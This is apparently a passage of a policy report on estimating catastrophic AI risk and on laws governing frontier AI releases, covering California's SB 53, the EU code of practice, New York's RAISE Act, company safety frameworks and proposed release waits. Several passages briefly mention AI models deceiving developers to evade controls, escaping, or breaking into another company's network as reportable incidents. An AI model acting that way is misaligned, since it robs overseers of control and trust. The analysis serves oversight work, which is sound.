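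After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. Participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result, so conformity may explain some of this agreement. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started with a median of 0.18%, not very different from the whole panel's. The trial tested laboratory skills, but the risk of an epidemic also depends on how many people want to cause one.

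### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use such estimates without trusting them completely. A risk threshold sets a limit on risk, such as how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a certain disaster. A company would use it to decide where to set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding about a release. Regulators of American nuclear plants similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate.

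In the four-step attack example, suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than $25 million a year to the damage from such attacks. The model in the example adds $40 million, so it is over the limit. The added damage would reach the limit if the model raised success at the two steps to about 24%, so that becomes the capability threshold. Testers can measure whether people using the model reach it. An alert at 15%, where the added damage is a quarter of the limit, would allow for some error in the estimates.

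The same calculation can show whether safeguards are good enough. If filters stopped three quarters of the attackers from getting the model's help, the added damage would fall from $40 million to $10 million, and the company could release the model without exceeding the limit.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting with risk. A limit based on harm is closer than a test score to what the public cares about. It also lets a company compare dangers and spend its safety budget where it does most good. A company that sets the limit before seeing the results will find it harder to persuade itself that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And a company that commits to a level of risk, rather than to a particular filter, can switch to a better safeguard when one becomes available.

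They do not let the risk estimate alone decide, because they consider current estimates too unreliable. They also think regulators have the best claim to set the limits. Someone must decide how to weigh a model's benefits against its harms, how much to spend on reducing risk and how cautious to be about unknowns, and more data would not answer those questions.

The thresholds that companies have published tend to specify how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. Neither OpenAI's definition of severe harm nor xAI's includes a probability. According to Jackson and colleagues, xAI's definition starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could apply either definition and accept a 1 in 100 chance of the harm, or refuse a 1 in 100 million chance.

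### Objections to putting numbers on catastrophe

A precise figure can give a guess more authority than it deserves. An executive who hears that the risk is 0.3% may not learn that the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. If the limit were 0.1%, the same survey could support either releasing the model or withholding it. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They could easily do so without an obvious falsehood when the estimate is the product of many probabilities. Lowering the probability of each of the four steps in the attack from 10% to 7% would cut the final estimate by about three quarters.

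Any catastrophe left off the list is treated as having zero probability, so the total is too low even if the other estimates are perfect. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their process would miss some events, and they warn that analysts who had worked through many stories might become overconfident about the rest.

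A different problem is that the worst possible outcome can dominate the estimate. The damage from a nuclear accident or a plane crash has a fairly clear upper limit, but some AI researchers take human extinction seriously as a possible result of their work. Suppose reviewers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people and a 1 in a million chance of one that kills all eight billion. The first contributes 100 expected deaths and the second 8,000, so the total depends almost entirely on the less certain probability. Counting the loss of future generations would make the second figure larger still. The model in *Dark Speculation* avoids this by assuming that the average loss is finite, and Carpenter and colleagues caution against imposing the tightest restrictions merely because someone can describe an extinction scenario.

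These are good reasons not to let one number decide a release, but weaker reasons for having no number, because a company that releases a model has already judged the risk to be acceptable. Suppose a release is worth $5 billion more to society than waiting, and the feared catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Going ahead makes sense only if the release adds less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of that catastrophe. The company's decision depends on this figure even if the company has never written it down. A company that considers only its own profits and losses may accept a much higher chance, which is another reason for outsiders to want the figure.

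### The case for publishing the estimates

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a version of this argument in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about extinction from advanced AI. They write for themselves, not for the whole institute. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or provided for estimating probabilities. They argue that if companies believe the chance of catastrophe is low enough to continue, they should publish their estimates for others to criticise.

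Collman and colleagues want those estimates to cover the review process as well as the model, including the chance that a company fails to anticipate a dangerous ability or that its tests miss one. They write that mature industries assume "we have probably missed something important". Anthropic's policy at the time left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand that ability well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding should make the estimated risk more uncertain, but doesn't justify leaving it out of the total.

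This partly answers the objection about missing scenarios. A company can add an explicit allowance for dangers it has not identified, and raise it whenever an incident surprises its reviewers. The allowance would be a guess, but leaving it out treats the risk from those dangers as zero. Publishing estimates also makes false precision easier to deal with, because critics who can see a range and its inputs can say which step looks wrong. Murray and colleagues hoped for this when they published figures that they did not want anyone to use for decisions.

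Collman and colleagues expect honest estimates to show that the companies should stop, and they consider disaster the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with current understanding. Readers who disagree can still accept the case for disclosure. If the companies' confidence is justified, publishing their reasoning would be one of the better ways to show it.

Anthropic's risk reports now give such estimates, but only in words. When the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", readers could not tell whether the estimated risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Even a rough numerical range would have shown the size of the increase and let readers check whether later evidence moved the estimate by a sensible amount.

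Published numbers would still come from companies that benefit when the numbers are low. The separation in *Dark Speculation* suggests having people outside the company make the estimates from its evidence. Those people could also forecast outcomes that will soon be known, such as the result of the next laboratory trial or the number of serious jailbreaks in the next six months. A poor forecasting record would be a reason to widen their ranges for the risk of an epidemic before the next release, though a good record would not prove those ranges right.

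## Laws that set when a review must happen

California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic risks and report the results. Neither requires the numerical estimates that Collman and colleagues wanted, but both turn some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for developers of the most advanced models: testing them, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Developers have until 2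 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No figure; four named risks and any others the developer identifies |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The most advanced models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations |
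| Before release | Publish a summary of risk assessments, on release day at the latest | Finish a full assessment, judge the risk acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office |
| After release | New report for a "substantially modified" model | New assessment if the case for accepting the risk weakens; updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Internal use | Summary of any risk assessment to the state, normally every three months | Tests at chosen points; use only if the risk is acceptable |
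| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act, not from the code. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start imposing them on 2 August 2026.

### What each law counts as a catastrophe

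Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material" and the model contributes to the harm in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

California's threshold of 50 people is far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the state's definition is narrow in other respects. It covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which criminals closely directed a model would probably not count. The deaths or damage must also come from a single incident, which excludes harms that build up across many separate conversations, however many people they affect.

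SB 53 also excludes information that is already available in much the same form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't use this exclusion to dismiss a danger on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same answers. This removes one way for each release to appear to add negligible risk while the total risk keeps rising.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) takes its definition of systemic risk from the AI Act. Such a risk must be specific to the most advanced AI abilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Every company that signs must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and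 harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, and the code gives risks to public mental health as an example.

Neither regime specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before a company has to hold back a model. The EU code requires companies to estimate probability as well as severity, but a word such as "moderate" is enough.

### Which models the laws cover

California's threshold for computing power is ten times the EU's, and it counts later training. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to refine it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the refinement brings the model under SB 53. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but SB 53 does not require it to publish a risk assessment.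 The fines also apply only to large developers.

The EU threshold could soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the code say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and they want the Commission to raise the threshold or take account of what models can do. Developers can measure computing power before training ends, but it is only a rough guide to danger.

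### One model under both regimes

Consider a company with $20 billion in annual revenue that trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It has signed the EU code and releases the model in both places on the same day.

| Date | Event | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Training begins | The company's published framework applies | The company tests the model at points it has chosen |
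| 1 April | Staff start using the model widely | The company reviews the risk as its framework describes, and sends the state a summary by 30 June | The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| 1 July | Public release | It publishes a transparency report | It has finished a full assessment and sends a report to the AI Office |
| 1 September | The model breaks into another company's network, but nobody is hurt | Probably no report | First report due by 6 September |
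| 1 January | An update makes the model much better at hacking | New report if the company considers the model "substantially modified" | New full assessment and updated report before the update goes out |

If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, California might receive its first SB 53 summary the day before the public gets access. The summary could also arrive after the release if internal use is shorter. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview for only six weeks before its system card appeared. The law keeps these summaries out of public records, so outsiders can't use them to check a company's decision.

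The EU code requires a company to keep assessing risk throughout development. The company chooses when to run these lighter tests, and can tie them to changes in computing power, access or tools. Its first full report is not due until the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send a short interim version by that date and the full report up to 15 working days later.

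California law and the EU code differ most on which updates require a new review. California lets each developer define "substantially modified" in its own framework, so a company could choose a definition that few updates meet. Under the EU code, the company must check whether its earlier reasons for accepting the risk still hold. More training, a new tool or more computing power per answer could undermine those reasons. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the update.

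Both regimes would also limit how far a company could rely on a label such as "experimental" to avoid a review. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to use that exception for a public trial, but the argument would be weak if hundreds of millions of people had access.

### Incidents that hurt nobody

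California's definition of a critical safety incident would miss many useful warnings. It covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control, but only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

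According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause harm. This spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but it also excludes near misses, which are the most important evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If 1 in 1,000 escapes by AI agents injured someone, the state could expect about 1,000 escapes before it received a report under the loss-of-control category.

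The EU code gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day rule. A company would also have to reconsider its risk assessment after a near miss. But the law firm Latham & Watkins found that the code's criteria for reporting serious incidents are unclear, which gives companies some discretion.

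### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators revise it. The amended version closely follows California's law, as Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

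New York also has a regulator, the Department of Financial Services, with broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department opened its registration portal in November 2026, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

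### Frameworks that companies write themselves

California and the EU both leave much of the substance of a review to the company's own framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, examined what twelve of these frameworks commit companies to do. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The researchers gave reasons, quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

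Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median | Combined best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

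Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. Risk analysis is harder to improve this way, since a company that adopted the best practices of all the others would still score only 39%, and some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. Two of the main weaknesses in reviews of rare catastrophes are in looking for risks that nobody has identified, where most companies scored close to zero, and in defining how much risk they would accept, where all scored below 25%.

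Stelling and her colleagues caution that low scores may be natural in a field with far less experience than aviation or nuclear power. They assessed whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the company kept the commitment or whether it worked, and some scores required subjective judgment. The standard also came from earlier work by members of the same group, so a low score partly reflects a company's different idea of good risk management. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

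Because SB 53 lets California fine companies for breaking promises in their frameworks, it could encourage them to write less specific ones. Suppose one company promises to halt a release if a model helps more than 5% of novices complete a dangerous task, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both models help 10% of novices and both companies release them anyway, California can show that the first company broke its promise but would struggle to show that the second did. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, which makes it easier to notice when a promise gets weaker.

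The EU code goes further by requiring a company to set measurable levels of risk, add a safety margin and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company still proposes its own limit on acceptable risk. It can meet the code's governance requirements by making an executive who does not run research or products responsible for monitoring risk. Stelling and colleagues found a median score of zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, so this would be a real change at many companies.

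The maximum fine also affects how well a law deters companies. If releasing a model a month early were worth $300 million to the imagined company, California's maximum fine of $1 million would do little to stop it, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. California may still influence companies through lawsuits and bad publicity, which can cost far more than the fine.

### California's first year

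*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California is putting SB 53 into practice. It describes a law that lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and has government bodies check their claims. The law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, since legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait.

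By November 2026, California's law still relied much more on trusting companies than on checking them. Singer and colleagues treat several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

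SB 53 helps explain this imbalance. The Office of Emergency Services can read what companies send it, but the law gives it no power to test a model or enter a laboratory. Officials depend partly on whistleblowers, and the law's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

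From 1 January 2027, outsiders will have slightly more information, because the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and developers covered.

### Proposals for a public power to stop a release

SB 53 does not let California block a release, even if officials think a company's assessment is wrong. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, and a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

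Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found ten gaps. These include the lack of legal powers to access models, verify companies' safety claims, demand evidence before release, or restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wants controls on internal use and training, and stronger safeguards for releases that a company can't reverse.

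The UK AI Security Institute tests models only when companies cooperate. The committee points out that this arrangement does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. The government's power to do so would be limited, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models. Britain could keep a service off its market but would struggle to stop people from downloading a model released abroad.

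Dario Amodei's plan is intended for American legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as the second part of Amodei's September call for a slowdown. The plan has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, far longer than Anthropic's own 14 days, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026).

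The wait restricts only a model's use in AI research, so a legislature would need a separate rule to prevent misuse by customers.

We can use the earlier example, in which 1,000 copies of a model each complete three eight-hour tasks a day, to estimate how much reviewers could learn in that time.

| Wait | Tasks completed | 95% upper bound if none fails | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure |
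|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 14 days | 42,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 4% |
| 60 days | 180,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 16% |
| 90 days | 270,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 24% |

Even after 90 days, reviewers would probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million tasks. The longer wait would help more with work that can't be sped up by running more copies of the model. Outside experts could spend weeks looking for an attack, and there might be time for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which ran from June to August. If a law required a wait but no tests, the wait might achieve very little.

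### Cost, capture and slower defence

A regulator with the power to stop releases would sometimes stop safe models. Suppose it reviews 50 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and its tests catch 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. It would flag an average of 5.8 models a year, about one in six of them dangerous. If a flag led to an outright ban, the public would lose many useful products. If it led to a month of closer testing, the public would lose much less, and the regulator could still stop the dangerous model. Long reviews would also be harder for small developers to afford, and the EU code already lets them file less detailed reports.

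Others worry that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow. Karpf was responding to the September plan, but the concern applies equally to the November one.

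Whether a waiting period would protect the leader depends on how legislators wrote it. If only the strongest model had to wait, a competitor six months behind could gain as much as 90 days on the leader. If every company had to wait after each large improvement, the leader could keep its advantage. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone else to draft the rule, but it doesn't show that a waiting period is a bad idea.

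Governments also need expertise that is concentrated in a few companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though they don't show that the report is biased. The people who led the drafting of the EU code wanted the Commission to hire many more specialists and pay them better, partly so that it could judge companies' evidence for itself.

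The objection about defence is strongest for hacking. Amodei argues that AI will be among the best tools for protecting people from other AI, so delaying a good model could leave them exposed. If attackers will have a similar model in 180 days and a regulator delays release by 90 days, defenders have only half as long to find and fix flaws. The regulator could reduce this harm by letting vetted defenders use the model during the delay, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a small hospital might not be among them. The Commons committee also notes that finding a flaw protects a service only if someone can install the fix. If the hospital needed 120 days to install it, a 90-day head start would leave it exposed for a month.
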